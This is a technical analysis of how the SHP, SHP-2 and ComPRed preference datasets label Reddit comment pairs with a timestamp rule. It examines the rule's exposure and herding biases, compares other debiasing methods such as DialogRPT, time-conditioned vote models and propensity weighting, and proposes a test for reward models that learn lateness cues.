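SHP's 385,563 pairs come from 18 subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers each. The subreddits were chosen because their posts usually ask a question or give an instruction, and their users value replies for being helpful. Answers also needed some objective basis, so r/askscience qualified and r/AskAmericans did not.

The number of pairs varies greatly by subreddit. r/AskEngineers supplies 62,888, while r/AskSocialScience supplies 3,041. The four largest, r/AskEngineers, r/AskCulinary, r/AskBaking and r/changemyview, supply more than half of the total, and the two about food supply a quarter. A model trained on all of SHP therefore learns a good deal about what users of the food and engineering subreddits upvote.

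Reddit makes it difficult to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts of a subreddit, so Ethayarajh and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time and used Reddit's search to find 25 posts similar to each. This gave them up to 7,500 different posts per subreddit. They collected at most 50 comments from each post, which allows up to 1,225 pairs per post before any other filter.

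They then applied several conditions besides the timestamp rule:

- The post is a text post from before 2023 that nobody has edited, and it is not marked as adult content.
- The post has a score of at least 10, and each comment has a score of at least 2.
- The post's author is neither a deleted user nor a moderator.
- Neither comment comes from a deleted user, a moderator or the author of the post.

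Some of these conditions also support the inference. If a poster rewrote the question partway through a thread, early and late comments might be answering different questions. Moderators can pin their own comments to the top of a thread, which would give a late comment unusual exposure. With a minimum score of 2, each comment has at least one more upvote than downvotes from other users. This is consistent with the positive approval rate that the proof requires, although a single net upvote is weak evidence of one.

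The team split the data by post, using roughly 90% of posts for training, 5% for validation and 5% for testing. The same comment can appear in many pairs, so splitting by pair could have put it in both the training and test sets.

Each row of the dataset holds the post, the two comments, and the comments' scores and posting times. The label is 1 if comment A was chosen and 0 if comment B was. The team randomized which comment comes first so that a model can't do well by always picking A. Two more fields give the number of seconds between the comments and the ratio of their scores. A developer can use these fields to verify the timestamp rule for every pair or to apply a stricter one. But no field records views or position on the page, so a developer can't confirm from the data that the later comment had less exposure.

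### A contradiction in the data card

SHP's documentation is inconsistent about the rule. In the introduction to the Stanford data card, the chosen comment is the later one. The description of the `seconds_difference` field matches this, defining it as the number of seconds, never negative, by which the chosen comment followed the rejected one. But the first selection criterion requires the chosen comment to be "no later than" the other.

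Rebuilding the dataset from that criterion would produce nearly the opposite of SHP. In the four-comment thread, it would keep the five ambiguous pairs and drop the pair with scores of 80 and 45.

The data show that the introduction is correct, so the criterion should almost certainly read "no earlier than". In the raspberry example, which also appears with its timestamps in a description of the later dataset *SHP-2*, the chosen comment is the Pectinex one. It scored 340 against 166 and was posted two seconds after the other. In 50 rows at the start of the r/AskAcademia training data, the chosen comment is always the later one, by four minutes to ten hours. In *Any Discussion in the original paper*, the team member also gives the filter as score(A) > score(B) and date(A) > date(B).

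The reply's condition excludes pairs of comments posted in the same second, while the data card allows a time difference of zero. This smaller discrepancy can affect few pairs, and both comments in such a pair would have had the same time to collect votes anyway.

The raspberry pair also shows how crude the rule is. A two-second head start adds almost no exposure, so it can't explain a score of 340 against 166, whichever comment came first. If the Pectinex comment had appeared two seconds before the other instead of two seconds after, the rule would have discarded the pair, even though the evidence would have been practically the same.

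### SHP-2

In July 2023 the team uploaded a much larger version, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* (2023). According to its documentation, it has 4.8 million pairs from 129 domains (70 subreddits and 59 StackExchange sites). The data viewer on the dataset's page shows 3.97 million rows, possibly because it covers only part of the data.

The timestamp rule is the same, and so is the mistake in the first selection criterion. In one StackExchange example, an academic wonders what to say if an author asks whether he reviewed their paper. The chosen answer, about a physicist who reviewed Einstein anonymously, has a score of 5 and was posted more than six hours after the rejected answer, which has a score of 2.

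StackExchange doesn't add a vote for the author, so a score there is upvotes minus downvotes. The proof doesn't change, because the author's vote cancels out of it. The team relaxed some of the other conditions for these sites, which they consider more strictly moderated than Reddit. A post needs a score of only 5, can have any number of answers, and may have been edited by its author before the answers appeared.

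The team also accepts StackExchange answers with negative scores, reasoning that they are more likely to be wrong than abusive and so are useful examples of what readers reject. This works well when the chosen answer has a positive score and the rejected one a negative score, since a difference in the number of viewers can't turn approval into disapproval. When both scores are negative, the timestamp rule can select the wrong pairs. A later answer may be at −2 and an earlier one at −6 only because fewer people saw the later one and voted it down. For two disliked answers, it is safer to infer a preference when the earlier answer has the higher score despite having had more viewers.

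The Reddit part of SHP-2 also seems to contain scores below 2, although its documentation repeats that the minimum is 2. Rows from r/architecture include comments with scores of 0 and 1. When the rejected comment has a score of 0, computing the score ratio would require dividing by zero, so the dataset lists a very large number instead, such as 1,000 for a pair with scores of 1 and 0. A developer who wants pairs with clear leads should therefore check the scores as well as the ratio.

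### The rule in ComPRed

*COMPO* (Kumar, Park et al., 2024) took the rule from SHP and stated it formally. Its dataset, ComPRed, has 1,371,271 training pairs from 187 subreddits and is meant for training language models to adapt to the preferences of a particular community.

Write a thread in subreddit $r$ as a post $q$ followed by comments $c_1, \dots, c_n$. Comment $c_i$ appeared at time $t_i$ and has $u_i$ votes. For every two comments in the thread, the dataset gains the entry

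$$(r, q, c_i, c_j) \quad \text{if } t_i > t_j \text{ and } u_i > u_j$$

with $c_i$ as the chosen comment and $c_j$ as the rejected one. Both inequalities are strict, so comments with equal times or equal votes never form a pair. Kumar and colleagues justify the rule as a way to avoid "recency bias". The name is slightly misleading, because the advantage they describe goes to older comments.

The entry includes the subreddit because the same two replies can have opposite labels in different communities. For example, r/Conservative and a subreddit for liberals may upvote different answers to a question about immigration. The SHP team mostly chose subreddits where people look for knowledge, while Kumar and colleagues looked for disagreement. They selected 71 subreddits about science, 63 about politics, 37 about gender and sexuality, 11 about finance and 5 about history. Just over half of the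 training pairs come from the gender and sexuality subreddits.

The comments come from an archive of Reddit data collected in April 2023. Kumar and colleagues removed pinned posts and comments, which protects against unusual exposure more directly than SHP's exclusion of moderators. They also removed edited comments, whose early voters may have read a different version from the one in the dataset. They then filtered out non-English text, posts that were not questions, and anything containing images or links. From what remained, they kept only pairs in which the chosen comment had at least twice as many votes as the other, and took at most five pairs from each thread.

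## What the timestamp rule leaves uncorrected

The timestamp rule can produce a wrong label when more people see the later comment than the earlier one. Suppose 1,000 people see the earlier comment and 6% approve of it, while 3,000 people see the later comment and 4% approve. The earlier comment gets 60 net votes and the later one gets 120, so the rule keeps the pair and labels the later comment as chosen, even though the earlier one had a higher approval rate.

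In a pair like this, exposure is reversed, because the later comment gets more views than the earlier one. The label is wrong here because the later comment had 3 times the views, which outweighed the earlier comment's 1.5 times higher approval rate. Reversed exposure doesn't always produce a wrong label. If 7% of readers had approved of the later comment, it would have won by even more, and the label would have been right.

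### How a later comment gets more views

Let $H$ be the number of people who see the earlier comment before the later one appears. Then $M$ more readers open the thread, and shares $v_1$ and $v_2$ of them see the earlier and the later comment. The later comment ends up with more views if

$$M\,(v_2 - v_1) > H$$

In the invented case, someone could have asked the question at night, and 200 people could have seen the earlier comment before the later one appeared in the morning. If another 4,000 readers arrived during the day, and 20% of them saw the earlier comment and 75% saw the later one, the totals would be 1,000 readers for the earlier comment and 3,000 for the later one.

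The surge makes the earlier comment's head start small compared with the rest of the audience, so a modest difference in position is enough to outweigh it. If the same share of the 4,000 had seen each comment, the earlier one would still be 200 views ahead. A head start of several hours can bring very few views if those hours were quiet. When two comments appear seconds apart, $H$ is close to zero, and the one with the better place on the page gets more views.

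Large audiences often arrive after the first replies. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* uses snapshots of the top 100 posts on r/popular, taken every two minutes for about 11 months. The typical post on the list was nine hours old, already had more than 800 comments, and had gained about 400 votes in the previous ten minutes. Posts stayed in the top 100 for six hours on average. Only 12% of the sampled posts were text posts, the only kind SHP accepts. But the SHP team started from the highest-scoring posts in each subreddit, which are the most likely to have reached a wider audience.

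By the time a post reaches r/popular, a new comment competes with hundreds of others. The comments that gain most from the surge in readers are probably those posted early enough to have some votes and a high position when it begins, though they need not be the oldest.

Reddit's "best" order can rank a later comment above an earlier one even if the later comment's approval rate is lower. Suppose 8% of the earlier comment's viewers upvote it and 2% downvote it, while 4% of the later comment's viewers upvote it and nobody downvotes it. The approval rates are 6% and 4%, as in the invented case, but "best" compares the shares of votes that are positive, which are 80% and 100%. The earlier comment's value in the formula cannot exceed 0.8 while its votes keep this proportion. The later comment passes 0.8 with its sixteenth upvote, which it should get after about 400 views, and ranks higher from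 then on. A label based on approval rates should favor the earlier comment, though a reader might prefer the one that nobody downvoted.

Some readers sort by newest, which puts every comment at the top for a while. Suppose they look only at the ten newest comments, and one reader in 100 writes a comment. It then takes about 1,000 readers to produce ten newer comments, so each comment gets about 1,000 views before it drops out of sight, regardless of when it was posted. The timestamp rule still works when exposure is equal like this. Later comments get more exposure than earlier ones if people stop commenting but keep reading, for example because a search engine sends them to an old thread. No new comments then displace the last ten, which collect views for as long as readers keep coming.

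### Evidence on how often this happens

Without view counts, researchers can't measure directly how often exposure is reversed, but studies of votes and posting time give indirect evidence.

Horne, Adalı and Sikdar (2017), in *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions*, studied comments from 11 subreddits over six months of 2013. In each subreddit, they compared comments in the top tenth by score with those in the bottom half. High-scoring comments tended to be posted later than low-scoring ones in r/AskReddit, r/science, r/news and r/4chan, and earlier in the other seven. Horne et al. suggest that r/AskReddit posts often stay on Reddit's front page for a day or more and attract several bursts of readers, who bring new comments and votes.

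However, they pooled comments from different threads. A popular thread lasts longer and has higher scores, so its late comments can outscore the early comments of quiet threads, even if early comments score higher within every thread. In one of their tests, a model that used only posting time never picked the top comment in any of the 11 subreddits, which is worse than guessing at random and suggests a fault in that test. SHP includes r/askscience and r/AskHistorians, where earlier comments did better, but none of the four subreddits where later comments did.

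Later comments can receive fewer votes even when a forum shows the newest comments first. Böwing and Gildersleve (2024), in *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums*, found this in 1.2 million comments on the website of the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, which uses this order by default. Each standard deviation increase in the time since publication (on a log scale) went with about 22% fewer upvotes and 24% fewer downvotes. The drop in both suggests that fewer people saw the later comments, presumably because most readers had already left. If those comments were simply worse, they should have had fewer upvotes but more downvotes.

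Two thirds of these comments were replies to other comments, and newspaper readers may behave differently from advice forum readers. But the result suggests that even a sort order that favors new comments doesn't usually make up for arriving late.

### Why the rule concentrates reversed exposure

Reversed exposure, where the later comment had more views, can be rare among all pairs but common among the pairs the rule keeps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the later comment had more views in 100 of 1,000 pairs and, helped by those views, won 80 of them. In the other 900 pairs it had fewer views and won only 90. The rule keeps the 170 pairs that the later comment won, and 80 of these (47%) have reversed exposure, compared with 10% of the original pairs.

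In general, let $r$ be the share of pairs with reversed exposure. Let $w_R$ be the share of those pairs that the later comment wins, and $w_O$ the share that it wins among the other pairs. The share of kept pairs with reversed exposure is

$$\frac{r\,w_R}{r\,w_R + (1 - r)\,w_O}$$

The rule keeps a pair only if the later comment wins. Extra views help it win, so the rule selects for extra views as well as quality. If the later comment had more views in only 1% of the original pairs, and win rates stayed the same, such pairs would make up about 7% of those kept.

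Pairs in which the later comment had more views are less concentrated among the kept pairs when later comments win more often without extra views. In the r/AskAcademia thread about presentations that run over time, the later comment won 35% of the untied pairs, compared with 17% in the invented example. If the later comment had more views in 10% of the pairs in a thread with that 35% rate, and won 80% of those, they would make up 8 of every 35 kept pairs, or 23%.

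Collecting more threads doesn't change these proportions. A developer also can't find the affected pairs in the finished dataset, because a later comment that won through extra views looks the same as one that won through quality.

### The link between the label and lateness

Apart from rare ties in posting time, the chosen comment is the later one, so a program given only the two posting times could label the dataset almost perfectly.

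In one sense, the timestamp rule strengthens the influence of posting time, which it was meant to remove. In the r/AskAcademia thread, a model could have been right on 65% of the untied pairs before filtering by always picking the earlier comment, whereas after filtering it can be right on all the remaining pairs by always picking the later one.

The pattern also holds for individual comments. In a thread of $n$ comments, the comment in position $k$ can be chosen only over the $k - 1$ before it and rejected only in favor of the $n - k$ after it. If scores had nothing to do with posting order, the expected share of its kept pairs in which it is the chosen comment would be

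$$\frac{k - 1}{n - 1}$$

With 50 comments, the most that SHP takes from a thread, this is 8% for the fifth comment and 90% for the forty-fifth. Under the plain recipe, it would be 50% for every comment.

Reward models normally receive the text without the timestamps, so this matters only if the text reveals which comment came later. SHP randomly assigns comments to the A and B positions, but that wouldn't remove any clues in the wording.

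Later authors have several advantages that could leave clues in their replies. They have had longer to write, and they can read the earlier replies first. They can correct a mistake, combine several suggestions into one answer, or respond to details the poster has added in the comments. Readers may well prefer the result, in which case the label is right and the model learns something useful.

Some of these features are valuable only in the thread. A comment that begins by correcting another reply helps people who have just read that reply. SHP includes the post and the two comments but not the rest of the discussion, so a model trained on it might learn to reward phrases such as "as others have said". A chatbot trained on that model's scores could then start correcting earlier replies when there are none.

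### Evidence that later authors write differently

The closest measurement of a later author's advantage on Reddit comes from the mental-health subreddits, where Ye and colleagues found that comments from the first half hour were of lower quality. They also found that empathy and the use of personal experience rose slightly after the first hour. But after they removed Reddit's official bots, only about 4% of comments came from the first half hour. If other subreddits are similar, better writing by later authors can explain few of the cases in which a later comment outscored an earlier one.

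On r/changemyview, users post an opinion for others to argue against and award a delta to replies that change their mind. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) finds that the challengers who earned deltas had engaged more with other challengers, particularly influential ones. This fits the idea that people argue better after reading what others have written. But these challengers had also made more arguments overall, and much of this engagement probably took place in replies to other comments, whereas SHP compares top-level comments.

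In contrast, *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study of the same subreddit, found an advantage for early challengers. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely as the tenth to earn a delta, even though late challengers might have benefited from reading earlier attempts. The early advantage remained when the analysis included only people taking part for the first time, so experienced users who reply quickly don't explain it. Some of the advantage may arise because a poster who has just read two convincing replies might read the tenth less carefully, or find that it repeats an argument that has already changed their mind.

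The *Der Standard* comments give more direct evidence that a comment's text can reflect when it was posted. Böwing and Gildersleve found that later comments in a discussion had a more varied vocabulary and less in common with the article. They also tended to be harder to read, although the very latest were easier than those in the middle. Replies to other comments could partly explain this, since they tend to come later and stray from the article. Top-level comments on Reddit may therefore differ less with posting time.

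### A test for learned lateness

No published study seems to have tested whether reward models trained with the timestamp rule favor later comments because they are later. When the SHP team developed the rule, they found that the easiest labels to learn in their unfiltered pairs were those where the later comment had won. This is somewhat reassuring, because if earlier comments won most of those pairs, as they did in the r/AskAcademia thread, those labels should have been harder to learn for a model that relied on signs of lateness. But those models were trained on unfiltered pairs. Once every chosen comment is the later one, signs of lateness always predict the right label, so training encourages the model to use them.

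A test could start by training a model to guess, from the text alone, which of two comments in a thread came later, using pairs drawn at random regardless of score. If the model is right half the time, the text doesn't reveal the order. If it is right 60% of the time, a reward model could reach 60% accuracy on SHP just by recognizing later comments. The usual evaluation on held-out pairs would not reveal this, because the timestamp rule filtered those pairs too.

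In the next step, human judges would compare pairs of comments without seeing their scores or posting times. The researchers would then measure how often the reward model agrees with the judges when they prefer the earlier comment and when they prefer the later one. If the model agreed on 75% of the pairs where the judges prefer the later comment but only 60% of the others, it would have a preference for later comments that the judges don't share. Repeating the test with a model trained on the plain recipe would show whether the timestamp rule caused that preference.

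Much of the material already exists. Stanford has released SteamSHP, a pair of preference models trained on SHP and Anthropic's helpfulness data, and SHP includes each comment's posting time. A researcher could also form new pairs from SHP's comments, including pairs in which the earlier comment has the higher score. The main expense would be paying the judges.

### Good answers that came first

The first comment in a thread can be rejected but never chosen, and the second can be chosen only over the first. The earliest answers therefore appear in the filtered training data mainly as examples of what readers liked less.

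The r/changemyview result suggests that the timestamp rule removes good material. The first two challengers were the most likely to persuade the poster, yet between them they can provide the chosen comment in at most one pair. A delta records one person's change of mind, so an early reply that earned one may not have been the most popular, but it did what the poster had asked for. r/changemyview accounts for about 11% of SHP's pairs.

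The timestamp rule probably discards more data from some questions than from others. If a question has a short factual answer, the first competent reply may settle it, and people who agree will upvote that reply instead of writing their own. Such a thread may produce no pair in which the best answer is chosen. A late comment has more chances to overtake an early one when the question invites long answers from many people. The filtered data may therefore overrepresent open-ended questions, even if every label is right.

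### Herding for and against the later comment

The rule also takes votes at face value, although the random-vote experiments found that a score on display can influence later voters. Suppose herding multiplies the approval rates of the earlier and later comments by $h_1$ and $h_2$. If the later comment has the higher score and no more views, the most that follows is

$$\frac{a_2}{a_1} > \frac{h_1}{h_2}$$

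where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the approval rates that the comments would have had without displayed scores.

If the earlier comment has built up a lead by the time the later one arrives, herding probably helps the earlier one. The later comment then has to overcome an inflated upvote rate as well as a head start, so the label is more reliable if it still wins. But the later comment might get a few lucky votes in its first minutes and benefit from herding too. Suppose 1,000 people see each comment, and without visible scores the net upvote rate would be 5% for the earlier one and 4.5% for the later one. If herding raises only the later comment's rate by a quarter, it gets 56 net votes against 50 and is wrongly labeled as preferred.

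Herding can also change how many readers see a comment. Glenski and Weninger warned that a single early downvote may push a comment out of the default view in a large thread. If this happens to the earlier comment in a pair, the later one may get more readers. If the later comment gets the downvote instead, it may never win a pair it should have won.

According to Stanford's data card for SHP, herding may make the labels differ from those that independent voters would produce, and models trained on the labels may not generalize to settings where people vote without seeing the current score. Timestamps can't correct this, because they record when a comment appeared but not its score when each person voted.

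### Where the rule still improves on scores alone

The timestamp rule is hard to satisfy when exposure falls with posting time. If the earlier comment has twice as many views, the later one needs more than twice the earlier one's approval rate to be expected to score higher. The plain recipe also keeps pairs in which the earlier comment won with a larger audience.

The earlier comment's extra views also make it less likely that a worse later comment will outscore it by luck. Suppose 5% of viewers upvote the earlier comment, 4% upvote the later one, and nobody downvotes. If 500 people see each, the later comment has about a one in five chance of scoring higher. If 1,000 people see the earlier comment and 500 see the later one, that chance falls to roughly one in 10,000.

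Ye and colleagues found some support for this reasoning when they compared ways of breaking ties. If two comments have the same number of votes, the later one has usually earned them from fewer viewers, so it should tend to be better. The top tenth of comments was better than the next tenth when they broke ties randomly or in favor of newer comments, but not when they favored older ones. This suggests that the older comments in those ties were worse than average, though some early comments came from bots, which may have contributed to this.

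Whether the rule gives cleaner labels overall depends on how common reversed exposure is. The example of 1,000 invented pairs can be extended by assuming that the less-liked comment won in half of the 80 pairs where the later comment won with extra views, in 5 of the 90 where the later comment won without extra views, and in a third of the 810 where the earlier comment won with extra views. When the earlier comment won despite having fewer views, its label is right.

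| | Pairs | Pairs the rule keeps | Wrong labels under the rule | Wrong labels under the plain recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed exposure | 100 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Other pairs | 900 | 90 | 5 | 275 |
| Total | 1,000 | 170 | 45 (26%) | 315 (32%) |

The rule still has the lower error rate, though by less than the reasoning behind it would suggest. If reversed exposure affected 200 of the 1,000 pairs and the other proportions stayed the same, about 35% of the rule's labels would be wrong, compared with 32% for the plain recipe. The two methods have equal error rates when about 16% of pairs have reversed exposure. This threshold depends on the invented proportions, but a threshold exists whenever extra views make later comments win often enough.

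The timestamp rule should make fewer errors than scores alone in threads where early comments keep their larger audience. Votes on the mental-health subreddits and on *Der Standard* suggest that early comments usually do. But those results are averages, and average votes can fall steadily with posting time even if more people saw the later comment in a sizable minority of pairs. View counts for even a few thousand Reddit comments would show how large that minority is.

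## Other ways to control for exposure

Three years before SHP, researchers limited the effect of posting time by comparing only comments posted close together. Others have given the model the posting time as an input, used a measure of votes in which exposure cancels out, or tried to estimate how much a comment's position added to its score. None of these methods assumes that the later comment had no more views than the earlier one, but they rely on other assumptions or on data that forums rarely publish.

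### Comments posted within an hour

DialogRPT is a set of models that rank replies in a conversation by the feedback they are likely to get. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (2020), Gao, Zhang and colleagues trained the models on 133 million pairs built from Reddit threads from 2011 and 2012. For about 41 million pairs, the feedback was upvotes minus downvotes. For others, it was the number of direct replies or the length of the conversation that followed.

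Gao and colleagues plotted feedback against posting time for comments with the same parent, and found that early replies tended to attract more replies and upvotes. They suggest that social influence and differences in visibility may contribute to this. To reduce such effects, they accept a pair only if it meets four conditions:

- Both comments reply to the same context, meaning the post and any comments above them in that branch of the thread.
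- The comments appeared no more than an hour apart.
- The chosen comment's feedback exceeds the other's by a set margin.
- The chosen comment does not have more downvotes than upvotes, although the rejected one may.

Either comment in a pair can be the earlier one, so the first comment in a thread can be the chosen one. The two raspberry comments, posted two seconds apart, would pass the time condition whichever came first. The method assumes that an hour's head start makes little difference, so that $N_1 \approx N_2$.

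DialogRPT pairs comments posted close together in time, which breaks the link the timestamp rule creates between being posted later and being preferred. Always picking the later comment would fail on many DialogRPT pairs. A weaker link in the opposite direction probably remains, because the earlier comment still has a small advantage. The text should also reveal less about which comment came first, since two people who reply within minutes of each other have had similar chances to read the rest of the thread.

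The effect of an hour's delay depends on how quickly readers arrive. Suppose one comment is posted at the start of a thread and another an hour later, and readers see every comment posted so far. If readers arrive steadily over 24 hours, the second comment misses about 4% of them. If half arrive in the first hour, it misses half, and it needs more than twice the first comment's approval rate to have the higher expected score. In the browsing logs from 2015–16, most interactions with a subreddit's posts came within an hour or two of submission, which suggests that many threads are closer to the second case.

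Comparing only comments posted within five minutes of each other would help in fast threads but leave few pairs in slow ones. A developer could instead limit how many other comments were posted between the two, as a rough substitute for the number of readers who visited the thread in that time.

Neither kind of window controls for position. If two comments appear a minute apart, the first to get a few votes may move up the page and stay there. When this happens by chance, the errors are closer to random noise than to a consistent advantage for early comments. Gao and colleagues accept that social influence and visibility might still affect their pairs. To reduce these effects, they also had five people judge each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies, and could use those judgments to decide how much weight to give each kind of feedback.

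### Posting time as an input

Another approach is to keep comments from different times and give the model their posting times. Park, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *VALUESCOPE* to study the norms of 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance. They fine-tuned DialogRPT separately for each subreddit to predict a comment's net votes. They used top-level comments from 2019 to 2023 and dropped any made more than a day after the post. They also dropped edited comments and those less than a day old when the data was collected, which might still have been gaining votes.

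The models predict the logarithm of net votes. This suits the exposure model, because a logarithm turns the product of exposure and approval into a sum:

$$\log(N \times a) = \log N + \log a$$

If exposure depends only on posting time and approval depends only on the text, a model can learn exposure and approval separately. To compare two replies, the developer gives both the same posting time, so the exposure terms cancel and only the difference in approval remains.

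Park and colleagues tested four versions of the input. Accuracy is the share of comment pairs where the model correctly predicts which comment has more net votes.

| Input | Average accuracy over 13 subreddits |
|---|---|
| Comment | 61.7% |
| Comment and post | 66.1% |
| Comment, post and time | 73.9% |
| Comment, post, time and author | 73.5% |

Adding the time improved accuracy by almost 8 percentage points, compared with about 4 for adding the post. The gain from time ranged from 3 points in r/wallstreetbetsnew to more than 14 in r/askwomen. Adding the author's identity raised accuracy from 67.3% to 69.8% in r/libertarian but did not help on average.

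These gains show that posting time helps predict votes, but not that the model has become better at recognizing what people prefer. The test labels come from unadjusted scores, so a model can score higher on the test by predicting more votes for early comments. The comments in the test pairs were also sampled at random, apparently with no requirement that they come from the same thread. If so, the post and the time could help the model recognize busy threads as well as good comments.

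A chatbot's reply has no posting time, so the developer has to supply one, and can give every candidate reply the same time. Park and colleagues did something similar when they compared real comments with machine-written rewrites that changed one feature, such as formality. They gave each rewrite the same context as the original, including the time. In their illustration, the model predicts a score of 2 for "ty!" and 5 for "thank you", and they attribute the difference to formality.

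The ranking of two replies may depend on the posting time assigned to both, unless time and text contribute separately to the predicted score. Suppose the model predicts that a joke will outscore a careful answer if both are posted after ten minutes, but that the careful answer will win if both are posted after ten hours. The developer's choice of time would then determine which reply gets the higher reward. Averaging the predictions over the posting times of real comments would be safer. These times should fall within the first day, because the training data included no later comments.

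The method also assumes that, among comments posted at the same time, remaining differences in exposure are unrelated to the text. This assumption fails if a funny first line earns a few quick votes that move a comment up the page. Adding the comment's rank as another input would not easily fix this, because rank is partly a result of the votes that the model is meant to explain. If late comments are usually longer, it may also be hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of time.

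### Does PrefPalette control for time?

In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) built on this work with a model that predicts votes in 45 subreddits using 19 attributes of a comment, such as humor, politeness and the values it expresses. They treat the comment with more upvotes in each pair as the preferred one, and their description of how they built the pairs doesn't mention matching posting times.

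However, PrefPalette does seem to receive the time as an input. Li and colleagues credit time metadata with keeping three of their models, including PrefPalette, accurate on later data. Without its attributes, PrefPalette also has the same average accuracy (83.7%) as their version of ValueScope, a DialogRPT-style model with time added. If this reading is correct, PrefPalette controls for time in the same way as ValueScope.

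Li and colleagues trained the models on comments from 2022 and then tested them on comments from January 2023:

| Model | Accuracy on 2022 data | Accuracy on January 2023 data |
|---|---|---|
| DialogRPT-style model | 80.9% | 56.2% |
| The same with time (ValueScope) | 83.7% | 68.0% |
| PrefPalette | 84.9% | 69.3% |

Adding posting time raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on the 2022 data and 12 on the later data. Li and colleagues conclude that time metadata can make a model more robust. But the model may be relying on exposure. Early comments still get more votes in a new month, so posting time remains a good predictor even when patterns in the text no longer apply. Without posting times, the model's accuracy was only 56.2%, little better than guessing. To measure how well the models predict preferences, researchers would have to give both comments in each pair the same posting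 time and compare the predictions with human judgments.

### The share of votes that are positive

Exposure also cancels out if the developer compares the share of each comment's votes that are upvotes. Suppose that $N$ people see a comment, and that shares $u$ and $d$ of them upvote and downvote it. The expected share of positive votes is roughly

$$\frac{N u}{N u + N d} = \frac{u}{u + d}$$

The number of viewers no longer matters, so the developer can ignore posting times. The method does require separate counts of upvotes and downvotes. For a Reddit post, the developer can estimate these from the score and the percentage of positive votes. For example, a post with a net score of 8 and 75% positive votes has 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes. SHP's comments come with only a net score, so the developer can't use this method to relabel them. The method is possible with StackExchange's archive, which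 distinguishes upvotes from downvotes.

*Der Standard* shows both upvote and downvote counts on its website, and its comments provide a partial test. Böwing and Gildersleve subtract each feature's effect on downvotes from its effect on upvotes, and call the result the relative voting preference. Late comments get fewer votes of both kinds, but the two effects nearly cancel, and each standard deviation of lateness raises upvotes relative to downvotes by only about 3%. We would expect this if the remaining viewers judge comments much as before.

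The effects don't cancel for replies deep in a conversation. Each standard deviation of depth goes with 50% fewer upvotes but only 36% fewer downvotes, so upvotes fall by about 21% relative to downvotes. Böwing and Gildersleve think long arguments explain this. The people who reach a deep reply may be the ones arguing, and may be quicker to downvote than the average reader. Preference pairs made from top-level comments avoid this problem.

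The method assumes that people inclined to upvote and people inclined to downvote see the same comments. *Der Standard* lets readers sort by most upvotes or most downvotes, and readers who sort by downvotes may vote differently from those who sort by upvotes. If critics are twice as likely as supporters to see a comment, its share of positive votes will be too low however many votes it gets.

A positive share also measures something different from the approval rate. Like Reddit's "best" order, it can favor a bland reply that nobody downvoted over one that many readers liked and a few disliked.

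When nearly all votes are upvotes, many comments have similar upvote shares, so one or two downvotes can decide the label. The lower bound that the "best" order uses would guard against small samples, but it rises with the number of votes, so it would partly bring back the effect of exposure.

### Weighting votes by the chance of being seen

Search engines have a similar problem with clicks, because users are more likely to look at results near the top. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016), Joachims and colleagues proposed correcting for this with inverse-propensity weighting, which gives more weight to clicks on results that users were less likely to look at. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) defines the propensity as the probability that a user looks at the result at a given rank. Each click gets a weight of one divided by this probability.

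On a forum, the propensity $p$ would be the share of a thread's readers who see a comment. If $M$ people read the thread, the comment should get about $M \times p \times a$ net votes. Dividing by $p$ leaves $M \times a$, the votes it would have got if everyone had seen it. Suppose that 1,000 people read a thread with these two comments:

| | Top comment | Lower comment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of readers who see it | 80% | 20% |
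| Approval rate | 5% | 10% |
| Net votes | 40 | 20 |
| Weight per vote | 1.25 | 5 |
| Weighted votes | 50 | 100 |

The plain recipe would choose the top comment. Weighting reverses the label and recovers the ratio between the approval rates.

In place of an assumption about which comment had more views, the developer now needs to know the propensities. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) uses the formula

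$$p = \left(\frac{1}{\text{rank}}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $\eta$ is the severity of position bias. If $\eta$ is 0, rank makes no difference. If it is 1, a user is a tenth as likely to see the tenth result as the first, and a click on it gets a weight of 10. With correct propensities, according to the same paper, training on weighted clicks converges to the model that would result from training on true relevance labels.

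Propensities are hard to estimate from votes or clicks alone, because good items tend to be near the top. The logged Reddit users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth, which would make $\eta$ about 0.6. But some of that difference is probably because the top posts were better. A weight of 4 for the tenth post would then be too large, and would overrate posts lower on the page.

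Such an error can have a large effect. If 500 people saw the lower comment in the example, rather than 200, its 20 votes would mean an approval rate of 4%. A developer who believed that 200 had seen it would estimate 10% and choose the wrong comment. Joachims and colleagues report that their method is robust to noise and to errors in the propensities. But in *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023), the propensities learned from real search clicks did not fall with rank as they should have. The researchers suspected that invalid clicks, deliberate attacks and the way results were presented had interfered. They switched to fixed weights based on the click ratio at each rank, rising from 1 for the first result to 2.51 for the tenth.

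Even correct weights magnify random variation in votes. A comment expected to get 20 votes will often get four or five more or fewer, and a weight of 5 turns that into a difference of 20 to 25 weighted votes. If nobody saw a comment, no weight can recover what readers would have thought of it. Weighting also doesn't correct for herding, and neither does dividing votes by views. Position changes over the life of a thread, so the developer would also need to know where each comment was ranked when readers arrived, which a final score doesn't show.

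### Instrumental variables on Stack Exchange

Economists often want to measure the effect of something they can't assign at random, such as education's effect on earnings. They can use an instrumental variable, which changes the suspected cause but affects the outcome only through that cause. For example, people who grow up near a college may be more likely to attend one. If growing up there affects their earnings in no other way, researchers can use nearness to a college to estimate the effect of education.

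Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, applied this method to votes on three Stack Exchange sites, covering English, mathematics and computer use, with about 1.9 million answers in total. They wanted to separate the effects of an answer's early votes and its position from the effect of its quality. This is difficult because good answers get more votes both early and late, and the sites rank answers by votes.

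They divided each question's history at the point where its answers had received a set share of their eventual votes, between 5% and 30%. The early score and the position at that point were the suspected causes, and the votes after it were the outcome. As instruments, they used the delay between the question and the answer, and the answer's place in posting order. The calculation has two stages:

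1. Predict each answer's early score and position from the two instruments and the author's reputation.
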